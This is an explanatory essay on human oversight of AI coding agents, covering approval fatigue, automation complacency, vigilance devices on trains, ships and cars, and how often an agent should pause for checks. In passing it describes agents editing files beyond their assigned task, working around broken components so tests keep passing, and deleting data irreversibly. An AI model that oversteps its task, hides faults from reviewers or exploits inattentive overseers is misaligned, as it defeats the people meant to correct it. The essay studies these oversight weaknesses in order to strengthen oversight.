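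Other interviewees described pressure to keep going. One often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and just test the result. This person had chosen not to read the prompts, so a brighter warning might have made little difference.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference. This matters when software uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future. A developer who approves 200 edits on the afternoon before a deadline hasn't necessarily decided that the agent should always be free to edit those files.

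Many practitioners still distinguish between requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on noticing that a request is unusual, which becomes harder as prompts grow familiar.

### When it makes sense not to read

Ignoring prompts can be reasonable if almost all of them are harmless. Akhawe and Felt make this point about SSL warnings. They cite earlier research which found that a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered false alarms because they were misconfigured.

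For an agent's user, reading a prompt saves time on average when:

share of prompts that matter × chance that reading catches the problem × time the problem would cost > time needed to read

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to read a prompt properly, catches 60% of bad requests when they read, and catches none when they click through. The 60% is roughly the share that people refused when they decided every action in Yan's simulated day. The table shows how much reading it would take, on average, to catch one problem.

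| Share of prompts that matter | Prompts read per catch | Reading time per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 167 | 56 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,667 | 9.3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,667 | 93 hours |

If a missed problem takes two hours to fix, reading every prompt is worthwhile when one in 100 contains a problem, but not when one in 1,000 does. If the fix takes 80 hours, or two working weeks, reading is worthwhile even at one in 1,000. Some losses are permanent. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved files or information that could not be fully recovered. Public reports probably overrepresent disasters, but a user who considers only the harm a mistake usually does will undervalue reading.

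Users also can't easily tell which row of the table applies to them. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a developer who sees 50 prompts a day has a 37% chance of seeing no bad requests in 20 working days. A month like that could convince them that the prompts are useless. Not reading the prompts may also be reasonable for them but bad for others, since an employer or customer may suffer most of the harm from a deleted database.

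The rational explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. More than a third of the warnings in the app-store study contained a forbidden permission, yet students still became less careful, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. Both explanations are probably partly true, and their balance will vary from user to user.

Both also support removing harmless prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a bad request, and software removes nine tenths of the harmless prompts and none of the bad ones. About one prompt in 100 would then be for a bad request, so users would spend 56 minutes reading for each one they caught, down from 9.3 hours. They would also have fewer repetitions to get used to. But if the software wrongly removed the prompt for a bad request, that request would run without the user seeing it.

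A higher share of bad requests doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. People in Yan's experiment did no better when a model had already screened out some of the harmless actions. But their session was too short for much fatigue to build up, so the benefits of screening might appear only over days or weeks of work.

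## What happens to a supervisor who no longer has to act?

Removing harmless prompts leaves people with less to do, which can make them worse supervisors. Researchers who study factories and cockpits worried about this long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator, who often has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Handling a failure requires more skill than normal operation, but an operator who has mostly watched will have lost some of that skill.

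Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't get that time. A developer who first looks at the library migration at step 40 does, because the code doesn't need an immediate response, but still has to reconstruct what happened.

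Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, also fades. Bainbridge, citing experiments published in 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The half-hour figure may not apply to an agent's record, where a great deal happens. But steps outside the task are still rare, and the user has to pick them out from hundreds of ordinary ones.

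Making operators log the readings was a traditional way to keep them attentive. Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Typing "continue" requires even less attention than writing down a number.

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't know anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it close to the surface of the Pacific. A coding agent can similarly work around a broken component so that the tests keep passing, and the user sees no sign of the fault until the workaround fails.

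### Watching a machine that usually works

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less well because it has usually worked. It comes from trusting the machine, unlike habituation, which dulls a person's response to the prompt. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a PC. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When a pointer drifted out of position, the system usually detected and corrected it. When it didn't, the participant had about ten seconds to notice and press a key.

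*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on the main experiment, which had 24 participants and 16 faults in every ten minutes. In one group, the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and nine for others. In the other group, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

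People in the alternating group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed. Those with unchanging automation caught only about 32%, according to *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), and this problem appeared after about 20 minutes. People who watched the gauges without automation caught over 75%.

Participants whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two. The automation's consistency seems to have mattered more than how good it was. The researchers had reasoned that people form an early view of how well a machine works and stop revising it if the machine's performance stays the same. When they switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the group that had had constant reliability improved, but still did worse than the group that had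 had alternating reliability.

The problem disappeared in a second experiment, where people had only the gauges to watch. They detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This is a concern for users of coding agents, who rarely just watch. They hand over work to free up time for something else, and some run several agents at once.

Experience helps but doesn't solve the problem. Eight pilots who tried the simulator caught about 70% of faults by hand and 55% with automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

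The automation in these experiments failed far more often than anyone would accept in an aircraft. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore studied automation that failed only once in a session. When participants also had other tasks, many missed the failure, especially if it came late. A user whose agent goes off task once after weeks of good work is in a similar position. Making the agent less reliable would be a poor remedy, since operators stop trusting a computer when its failure rate is artificially raised, as Bainbridge warned.

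### Complacent, or just busy?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and they will miss some failures even if they divide it as well as possible. On their account, a person is complacent only if they check the machine less often than would be optimal, given how often it fails and how serious its failures are. To show complacency, a researcher has to measure how often people check and work out how often they should have checked.

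In the flight simulator, each fault lasted ten seconds, so catching every one meant glancing at the gauges at least 60 times in ten minutes. If the automation missed only two faults in that time, a person would have to glance 30 times for each fault they caught. Someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults, which is roughly what people managed. The researchers had asked participants to supervise the automation but told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. Under those instructions, glancing every 30 seconds might have been sensible.

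Two of the results don't fit this explanation well. People whose automation missed seven faults had more reason to look than people whose automation missed two, yet they didn't catch a larger share of the missed faults. The alternating group caught far more under the same instructions without doing significantly worse at the joystick task. Complacency probably explains at least part of the gap, although detection rates alone can't show how often anyone looked.

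Similarly, Anthropic's testers may have trusted the agent too much, or they may have sensibly spent their attention elsewhere. A study could distinguish these explanations by recording which prompts and files people opened and comparing that with how often the agent went wrong and how much damage it could do.

### Ten minutes of doing the job

If watching makes people inattentive, giving them the job back for a while might restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using the same simulator over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, some participants monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Others did so only if they had been missing too many faults. A control group kept the automation throughout.

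Detection rates were low in every group for the first 40 minutes, at about 35% according to an early account of the study in Morrison's collection. In the ten minutes after the automation came back, the groups that could return to manual work caught about 60% of the faults it missed, compared with about 30% for the control group. The advantage then shrank. Experienced pilots benefited too. In a further experiment, participants did a second spell of manual work in the next session, and their detection rate stayed higher overall than it had been before the first spell.

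This is a large effect for a short intervention, and it outlasted the manual work. But the participants did the automation's job for ten minutes and had to find any faults themselves, which is more than confirming that the automation could carry on.

In the migration, the closest equivalent would be for the developer to convert the next billing file by hand before returning the work to the agent. They would have to open the code, which typing "continue" doesn't require, and might see that the file depends on the shared helper. They would then have a reason to watch what the agent did with the helper.

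The experiment doesn't prove that doing the work itself helped. No group spent the ten minutes resting or clicking a button to confirm that the automation should continue, so some of the benefit may have come from a change of activity. The manual work also reminded people how often faults occurred, which may have corrected an overly favourable view of the automation. If that was the main cause, showing users a list of the agent's recent mistakes might have a similar effect in less time.

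Maintaining the benefit also takes a lot of time. At the spacing in the follow-up experiment, a person would do the job by hand for ten minutes in every thirty, and few people who use an agent to save time would accept that. A person who needs a higher detection rate would have to work by hand more often.

Switching can itself hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants handed the joystick task to the automation between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Early results showed worse performance with more switches, though the effect was smaller when people chose the moment themselves. They may also have switched more when they were struggling. Later evidence is more encouraging. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 on moving work back and forth between people and machines, and found lower workload and moderate gains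 in performance and safety.

### Approving as a passive job

The standard definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. A person perceives what is there, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next. At step 12 of the migration, the developer would have to see that the agent is editing the helper, understand that the login code relies on it, and anticipate that the agent will rewrite the login code next. A permission prompt that shows a file path and a few changed lines covers only the first level, so the developer has to work out the other two.

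In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions using an expert system, a program that recommends what to do. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone. The levels of automation ranged from fully manual to fully automatic. At the levels in between, the system offered advice, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected.

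People with lower awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Awareness fell most under full automation and less at intermediate levels. Participants with automation still perceived the information in front of them but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively processing somebody else's solution.

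This is evidence for keeping some pauses, because people who took part in the decisions were better prepared when the system failed. It also suggests that two pauses of equal length can differ a lot in value. A developer who has to choose between changing the shared helper and making a separate copy for billing must think about what depends on the file, but one who is only asked to allow the edit can agree without working anything out. A person answering permission prompts fits Kaber and Endsley's description of a "passive information processor", someone whose job is to accept or reject a computer's actions, which they count among the roles people are ill-suited to.

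More involvement isn't always better, however. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove targets from a screen before they reached the centre, using ten levels of automation. The students removed the most targets when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They did worse when they and the computer both proposed strategies, possibly because this gave them too much to consider. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also reports that people were more aware of the situation when the computer made the decisions. People may have more attention for the whole situation when they don't have to make every choice.

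For a coding agent, this supports letting the developer decide what belongs in the migration while the agent writes the code. It gives less support to long joint planning sessions in which the agent keeps suggesting alternatives.

### Better on ordinary days, worse on bad ones

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) analysed the results of 18 experiments together. While the automation worked, more of it improved performance and tended to reduce workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to recommend or choose actions. Coding agents go well beyond analysis, since they choose actions and carry them out.

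Other researchers dispute how far this trade-off extends beyond laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so designers can't use data from small experiments to predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They would rather derive principles from observations of complex work. Wickens defends the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) as a useful model that designers can simplify or elaborate.

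Losing awareness during a run does less harm when an agent is writing code than when it is deleting emails, because a developer who reviews the code changes the next morning can usually still undo them. A fault in the flight simulator, by contrast, vanished after ten seconds, and a pilot whose autopilot fails has to act almost at once.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues draw on much of this research to make a stronger claim about agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people develop and maintain the abilities they need for oversight by doing the work themselves. An agent takes over that work, so the longer people rely on it, the less able they become to supervise it.

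Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and confident, and developers treat that approval as a sign of quality, training could favour plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. They don't show that this has happened.

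Their evidence comes from several fields, and only some of it concerns agents.

| What may decline | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Studies of software engineers using coding agents, and users' own accounts of tedious "babysitting" | Boredom in people supervising several drones, and laboratory work on automation |
| Understanding of the current work | Developers who felt distant from the code they had to review | Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment |
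| Skill and critical thinking | An experienced developer relying too heavily on an agent in an unfamiliar programming language | Doctors performing colonoscopies, and people writing essays with a chatbot |

The studies of agent users show people reviewing work superficially, but not that the same people once reviewed it well and got worse over months of supervising. A developer who trusts an agent to write code in a language they barely know may never have had the skill to check it.

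The best evidence of lost skill is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After doctors began using AI to help spot precancerous growths, they found growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. It also concerned a visual skill that doctors practise constantly, and skill at reviewing code may decline at a different rate or in a different way.

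The essay study is weaker support. It found lower connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote with a chatbot, but they were delegating a task, not overseeing an agent. The lower connectivity may also mean only that help made the task easier.

Much of the evidence is similarly about delegation, so the harm attributed to oversight in the slogan may come from no longer doing the work. If supervising is exhausting, employers could help by shortening shifts. But if people lose skill because they never write code, they need to write some, since shorter shifts would leave them rested but still unable to spot mistakes.

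People might also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. That justifies caution but doesn't show that the decline is permanent. In the flight simulator, attention recovered considerably after ten minutes of manual work. Skill probably takes longer to rebuild. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical.

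Practice of this kind can maintain a skill, but people have to acquire it first. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Software companies may face the same problem. Hochstein notes that Anthropic is hiring fewer junior engineers and looking for people who already have good judgment and can work independently. Hochstein warns that if the rest of the industry stops hiring juniors, there will eventually be no senior engineers.

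## What do trains, ships, cars and streaming services show about prompts to continue?

Other industries rely on people who rarely have to act, and some use prompts to check on them. A train driver may have to press a button every minute or so, and the driver of a car that steers itself may have to watch the road. If the person doesn't respond, the machine stops or raises an alarm.

A response to a prompt may show that someone is present, or that they are paying attention. A prompt can also give them a chance to decide whether to go on. A click on "continue" could mean any of these, so people can easily assume that a prompt achieves more than it does.

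### A train driver who kept answering

A vigilance device checks that a train driver is still responding. On the locomotives that the mining company BHP uses in Western Australia, the driver resets the device's 90-second timer by using the throttle, brakes or horn, or by pressing a button. If the driver does none of these, lights flash after 70 seconds, a tone starts after 75 and grows louder, and the emergency brakes come on at 90.

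Early on 2 March 2024, a BHP driver on a fourth consecutive night shift was moving a loaded iron-ore train up behind a stopped train. The official investigation, ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), found that the driver acknowledged four audible alerts in four minutes, each within five seconds of the tone starting, but never braked or reduced the throttle. Fourteen seconds after the last acknowledgement, the train hit the one in front at 12 km/h, but nobody was hurt.

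The driver remembered setting off but did not remember hearing or answering any of the alerts. After several days of broken sleep, they were probably barely alert and may have had a microsleep, a lapse of less than 15 seconds. Yet they later rated their alertness at the time of the collision as "ok, somewhat fresh".

At the third alert, the trains were 304 metres apart. If the driver had been unconscious and had not answered, the emergency brakes would have come on 11 seconds later, with more than 250 metres to spare. The ATSB says these devices can detect a driver who is absent or completely incapacitated, but are less effective when a driver is tired or distracted, because pressing the button can become a reflex.

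BHP proposed making the intervals random and requiring different actions for consecutive resets. Random intervals would stop drivers from pressing the button in anticipation, but this driver always waited for the tone. Varying the action seems more promising, since finding the right control takes some thought, but it still wouldn't show that the driver had seen the train ahead. BHP also added a check-in with another person during each shift.

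### Ships with the alarm switched off

A bridge watch alarm does a similar job on a ship. The officer on watch has to reset it every few minutes. If nobody does, it eventually sounds in another officer's cabin, alerting a second person in case the first is asleep or has left.

In October 2021, the cargo ship *Beaumaiden* ran aground off the Danish island of Bornholm. The Maritime Disciplinary Court of the Netherlands found that the master had drunk about a litre of wine that evening, gone to his cabin shortly before midnight and fallen asleep. The ship sailed on autopilot for about four hours with nobody on the bridge.

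The ship had a working watch alarm, but the master habitually left it off. According to The Maritime Executive's *Vessel Ran Aground After Master Fell Asleep in His Cabin*, he told investigators that it was "annoying" to keep leaving his chair to reset it every 3 to 12 minutes. If the alarm had been on, nobody would have been on the bridge to reset it, and it would have sounded in the chief officer's cabin, probably hours before the grounding.

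Investigators have also found watch alarms off on other ships. On the *Kairit* in October 2024, the chief officer fell asleep on watch after sending a crew member on a routine safety check. The watch alarm was off, and MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) says that the master found the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, with other alarms ringing that had not woken the officer. The watch alarm was also off when the container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground in Norway in May 2025 after the second officer fell asleep, according to Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off*.

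These cases show that people will disable a prompt that interrupts them for no apparent reason, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. They don't show how often crews switch off their alarms, because an alarm that wakes someone in time rarely leads to an accident report. The master of the *Beaumaiden* objected to where the reset button was. He might have left the alarm on if the button had been beside his chair, but a closer button is also easier to press without thinking.

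### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Some cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver must still watch the road and take over if necessary. Older versions of Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor in the steering wheel to check that the driver was paying attention. If the driver didn't move the wheel, the car displayed a reminder, then added sounds. Eventually, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

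In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to driver-assistance systems as they drove a Tesla for a month. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, about one every three miles. In about half the cases where the driver's hands were visible on camera, at least one hand was already on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough. Drivers could also stop a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee or turning a dial on it.

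By the fourth week, the rate of initial reminders had risen by 26%, while the rate of reminders that escalated had fallen by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the reminders became more unpleasant. They also spent more time with both hands off the wheel around the initial reminders, up 33 percentage points from the first week. Judged only by how quickly they responded, drivers would have seemed to be growing more attentive.

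The sample was small, and only 72 reminders escalated, so the 64% is a rough estimate. The effect on safety is also unclear. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary from the US insurers' road-safety institute, which took part in the study, notes that short lapses are less dangerous than long ones. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may have little value.

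A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures attention more directly. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on some motorways, warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds. In early 2024, two Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither driver braked or steered. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains why the cameras helped so little.

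A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked back and forth between the car's central screen and the road. His three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive because of these glances, but they weren't enough for him to notice a stopped car.

In the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen, but she was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a car of the same model, the system classed looking at the phone as looking at the road. She was also impaired and driving well over the speed limit, so the camera's mistake was only part of what went wrong.

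The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
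| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Classed as looking at the road | System must detect it |

The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Euro NCAP's rule for repeated looks would probably have produced a warning, unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds at some point. But he might not have heeded it. He had already received two warnings in those 30 seconds, the later one eight seconds before the crash.

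The NTSB considers Ford's combination of steering sensor and camera better than a steering sensor alone. It also sees more promise in cars designed to keep drivers involved, such as those that share the steering with the driver. These cars hold the lane less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged. This is consistent with the flight-simulator experiment in which people monitored automation better after doing its job themselves for ten minutes.

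Software for agents could similarly check whether the user opened the changes and for how long. But a user who knew the rule could open a file, wait and close it without reading it. Faure's hook, which ignores very short messages, has the same weakness, since a user can write a long message without having read anything.

### Turning off autoplay

When an episode ends on Netflix, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. A viewer who turns autoplay off has to press a button to continue. Both settings let people stop, but with autoplay off, the programme also stops if nobody does anything.

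*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested what happens when this pause returns. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States who had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned half to turn it off and half to leave it on for 10 to 17 days, and checked that participants complied using a browser extension. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the researchers could compare each group's viewing with its own previous six months.

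Turning autoplay off shortened the average viewing session by 17.6 minutes (p = 0.013) compared with the control group. Sessions had previously averaged about 56 minutes. People also watched 21 minutes less per day and took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't change detectably, so they don't seem to have made up for shorter sessions by coming back sooner.

This is good evidence that adding a pause can change how long people continue, but it leaves some doubt about why. Netflix's records show what played, not whether anyone was watching. Answering an open question before the study, six participants mentioned using Netflix to relax or fall asleep. If a viewer falls asleep with autoplay on, episodes can keep playing and lengthen the recorded session. Some of the 17.6 minutes may therefore be programmes that nobody would have seen. In that case, the pause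 stopped playback that was running unattended, much as a step limit stops an agent.

Effort could also explain part of the effect, since some participants had to find the remote. But others described making a decision. One said they often wouldn't play the next episode if they were up doing something else. Another realised, when pressing the button for the third time, that they were on their third episode.

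The statistical test compares the change with how much the same groups' viewing normally varied over time, so it provides less evidence about how other viewers would respond. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually press "next episode" without thinking. About half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off.

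### Dividing a supply into portions

Pauses divide an agent's work into portions, and consumer researchers have studied whether portions help people stop. Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman (2008) proposed that people consume less when the same supply comes in smaller units, because opening each new unit draws attention to how much they are consuming. Their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *How to trick yourself into eating less food and spending less money*, reports this effect for chocolates and gambling. People given divided supplies also took longer to decide and remembered more accurately how much they had consumed.

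*個包装クッキーの実験*, a short Japanese note on the paper, reports that 24 individually wrapped cookies lasted an average of 24 days, compared with six days for unwrapped ones. These figures are second-hand and come without details of the experiment, so they are a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

Partitions had less effect on people who weren't trying to limit themselves, and more effect when the form of the partition kept changing. In Washington University's press release about the research, *Control the urge to splurge*, Cheema warned that people might get used to small packs and start eating several at a time. A user who routinely types "continue" five times in a row is doing something similar.

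Direct replications are hard to find, and related experiments have found the opposite effect. *Flying under the Radar* (Coelho do Vale, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2008) found that small packages could increase consumption when people were thinking about self-control. A later paper, partly reproduced on the Korean page *소비자는 언제 더 많이 먹나요?*, also found that small packages increased consumption, and suggested that some people rely on the packages to control their eating.

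Buying small packages is not quite the same as dividing a fixed supply, so these results don't directly refute Cheema and Soman. But they suggest that a developer might feel an agent's run is under control because it stops every 25 steps, and so take less care at each stop.

### Knowing enough to decide

A driver who looks up sees most of what matters, such as a stopped car ahead, and doesn't need to know how it got there. But an agent's user has to reconstruct many steps that are no longer on the screen. At the 25-step limit in the library migration, a camera could confirm that the developer was looking at the agent's latest message, but not that they had scrolled back to the first edit outside billing.

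The Netflix viewer also has an easier decision. Someone who has just watched an episode knows how much they enjoyed it and whether they are tired, so they can choose sensibly in a few seconds. A developer might take twenty minutes to learn enough about the agent's work to decide whether it should continue.

Unlike a moving train, a paused agent does nothing while it waits, so its user can take as long as they need to read. Rushing the user to respond, as a vigilance device rushes a train driver, would waste this advantage.

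Success also has to be measured differently for agents. The autoplay experiment measured how much people watched, and many viewers would be glad to watch less. A developer doesn't usually want the agent to do less work, so shorter runs wouldn't show that a pause had helped. In the migration, a pause at step 25 succeeds if the developer goes back to step 12 and decides whether the login code should have changed at all.

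## How often should an agent stop for a person?

Checking an agent's work takes time, but an unchecked agent can work for a long time in the wrong direction. The best interval between checks depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how likely the user is to notice them, and how long the affected work takes to redo.

### The cost of checking and the cost of drift

Suppose an agent stops every k steps so that its user can check the work, and each check takes c seconds. At each step, the agent starts to drift with probability q. At each check, the user notices existing drift with probability d, the catch rate. Once the user notices, the agent has to redo every step since the drift began, at r seconds a step.

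Checking costs c/k seconds per step. Drift can start anywhere between two checks, so on average it runs for half an interval, or k/2 steps, before the next one. Each time the user misses it, it runs for another k steps. A user with a catch rate of d needs 1/d checks on average to notice, which means 1/d − 1 misses. The average number of steps wasted each time the agent drifts is therefore:

k/2 + k × (1/d − 1) = k × (1/d − 1/2)

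As long as drift is rare (q × k is small), the total cost is about:

cost per step = c/k + q × r × k × (1/d − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking but increase the cost of drift. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

k* = √(c ÷ (q × r × (1/d − 1/2)))

When d is 1, the formula above is the same as Young's formula, which computer scientists have long used to decide how often a long-running program should save its state. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that, on average, a fault comes halfway through the interval between saves. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) applies Young's formula to errors that go unnoticed until a check, as drift usually does.

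For illustration, suppose a check takes 30 seconds, drift starts once in every 100 steps, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds.

| Catch rate | Best interval | Cost per step at the best interval | Cost per step with a 25-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 steps | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 50% | 10 steps | 6 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| 13.6% | 5 steps | 13 seconds | 35 seconds |

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. The rate for drift could be quite different, so the last row only shows what happens when people miss most problems.

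A 25-step limit is nearly ideal for a user who catches every problem, but it leads to almost three times the minimum loss for a user who catches only 13.6% of them. But checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the loss by only 25%, so a rough guess at how often an agent drifts is good enough.

A more reliable agent can run longer between stops, but the best interval grows more slowly than the reliability. If drift started once in 1,000 steps instead of once in 100, the best interval would be only about three times as long.

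Many organisations let their agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a version of the square-root rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work at regular intervals and, if it found an error, sent the model back to the last check. When the researchers counted each check as equal to one model call, checking every 4 steps gave the lowest total of the intervals they tried. The best interval was 8 steps when a check counted as 4 calls, and 16 steps when it counted as 16 calls. The researchers had predicted all three intervals correctly. However, they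 tested the rule with a program that caught every error, and human reviewers miss some.

### When more checks catch less

Under the formula, a designer should add checks when the catch rate is low. But more checks may lower the rate further, as in Anthropic's study, where it fell from about 17% to 5% within a session.

Suppose the time losses are the same as before, and a user catches 17% of drift when the agent stops every five steps. The total time lost is about 11 seconds per step. If stopping every three steps tired the user so much that they caught only 5%, the loss would nearly double, to 22 seconds per step. The formula would still give three steps as the best interval for a 5% catch rate, because it doesn't account for how the interval affects that rate. To find the best interval, a researcher would have to measure the catch rate at several intervals.

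Improving the check may therefore help more than changing how often it happens. With a catch rate of 13.6%, no interval can bring the time lost below about 13 seconds per step. A check that caught half of all drift could take 137 seconds, more than four times as long, without increasing the time lost per step. It would also happen every 21 steps instead of every five, so the user would get fewer requests and might tire of them less.

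Spending longer on a check isn't enough if the person looks at the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than others.

This is also a problem for the formula, which treats every check as a fresh chance to notice. In the library migration, a developer who looks only at the passing tests will miss the login edits at every check. A developer who asks which files outside the billing folder have changed would see them immediately.

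More detail doesn't necessarily help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of how to display an agent's work. People missed small but consequential errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. Other designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much.

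### Actions that nobody can redo

The formula assumes that an agent can redo its work at r seconds a step. If the agent deletes a live database with no backup, a check one step later is as useless as a check 30 steps later. The expected loss is the chance of the deletion multiplied by the damage, and the interval k doesn't affect either.

An action that is hard to undo needs a check before it happens, so an agent should pause based on the type of action, not the number of steps since its last pause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checks where a person can still change the outcome. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand.

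Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a company is overspending on software. The agent can do the analysis without stopping, but the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first.

It can be hard to say which actions are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if compensation would cost too much. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely:

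- somebody has a full record of how things were before;
- whoever is undoing it can restore that state without anyone else's help;
- nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

A backup can't satisfy the last condition. Deleting a public post doesn't make its readers forget it. Restoring a backup can also do damage, for instance by overwriting changes a colleague has since made to the same file.

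Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo. They put 333 in the safest class, for actions that leave nothing to undo, and 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and the count of 115 may be too low. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and he rated 67 of the others as harder to undo.

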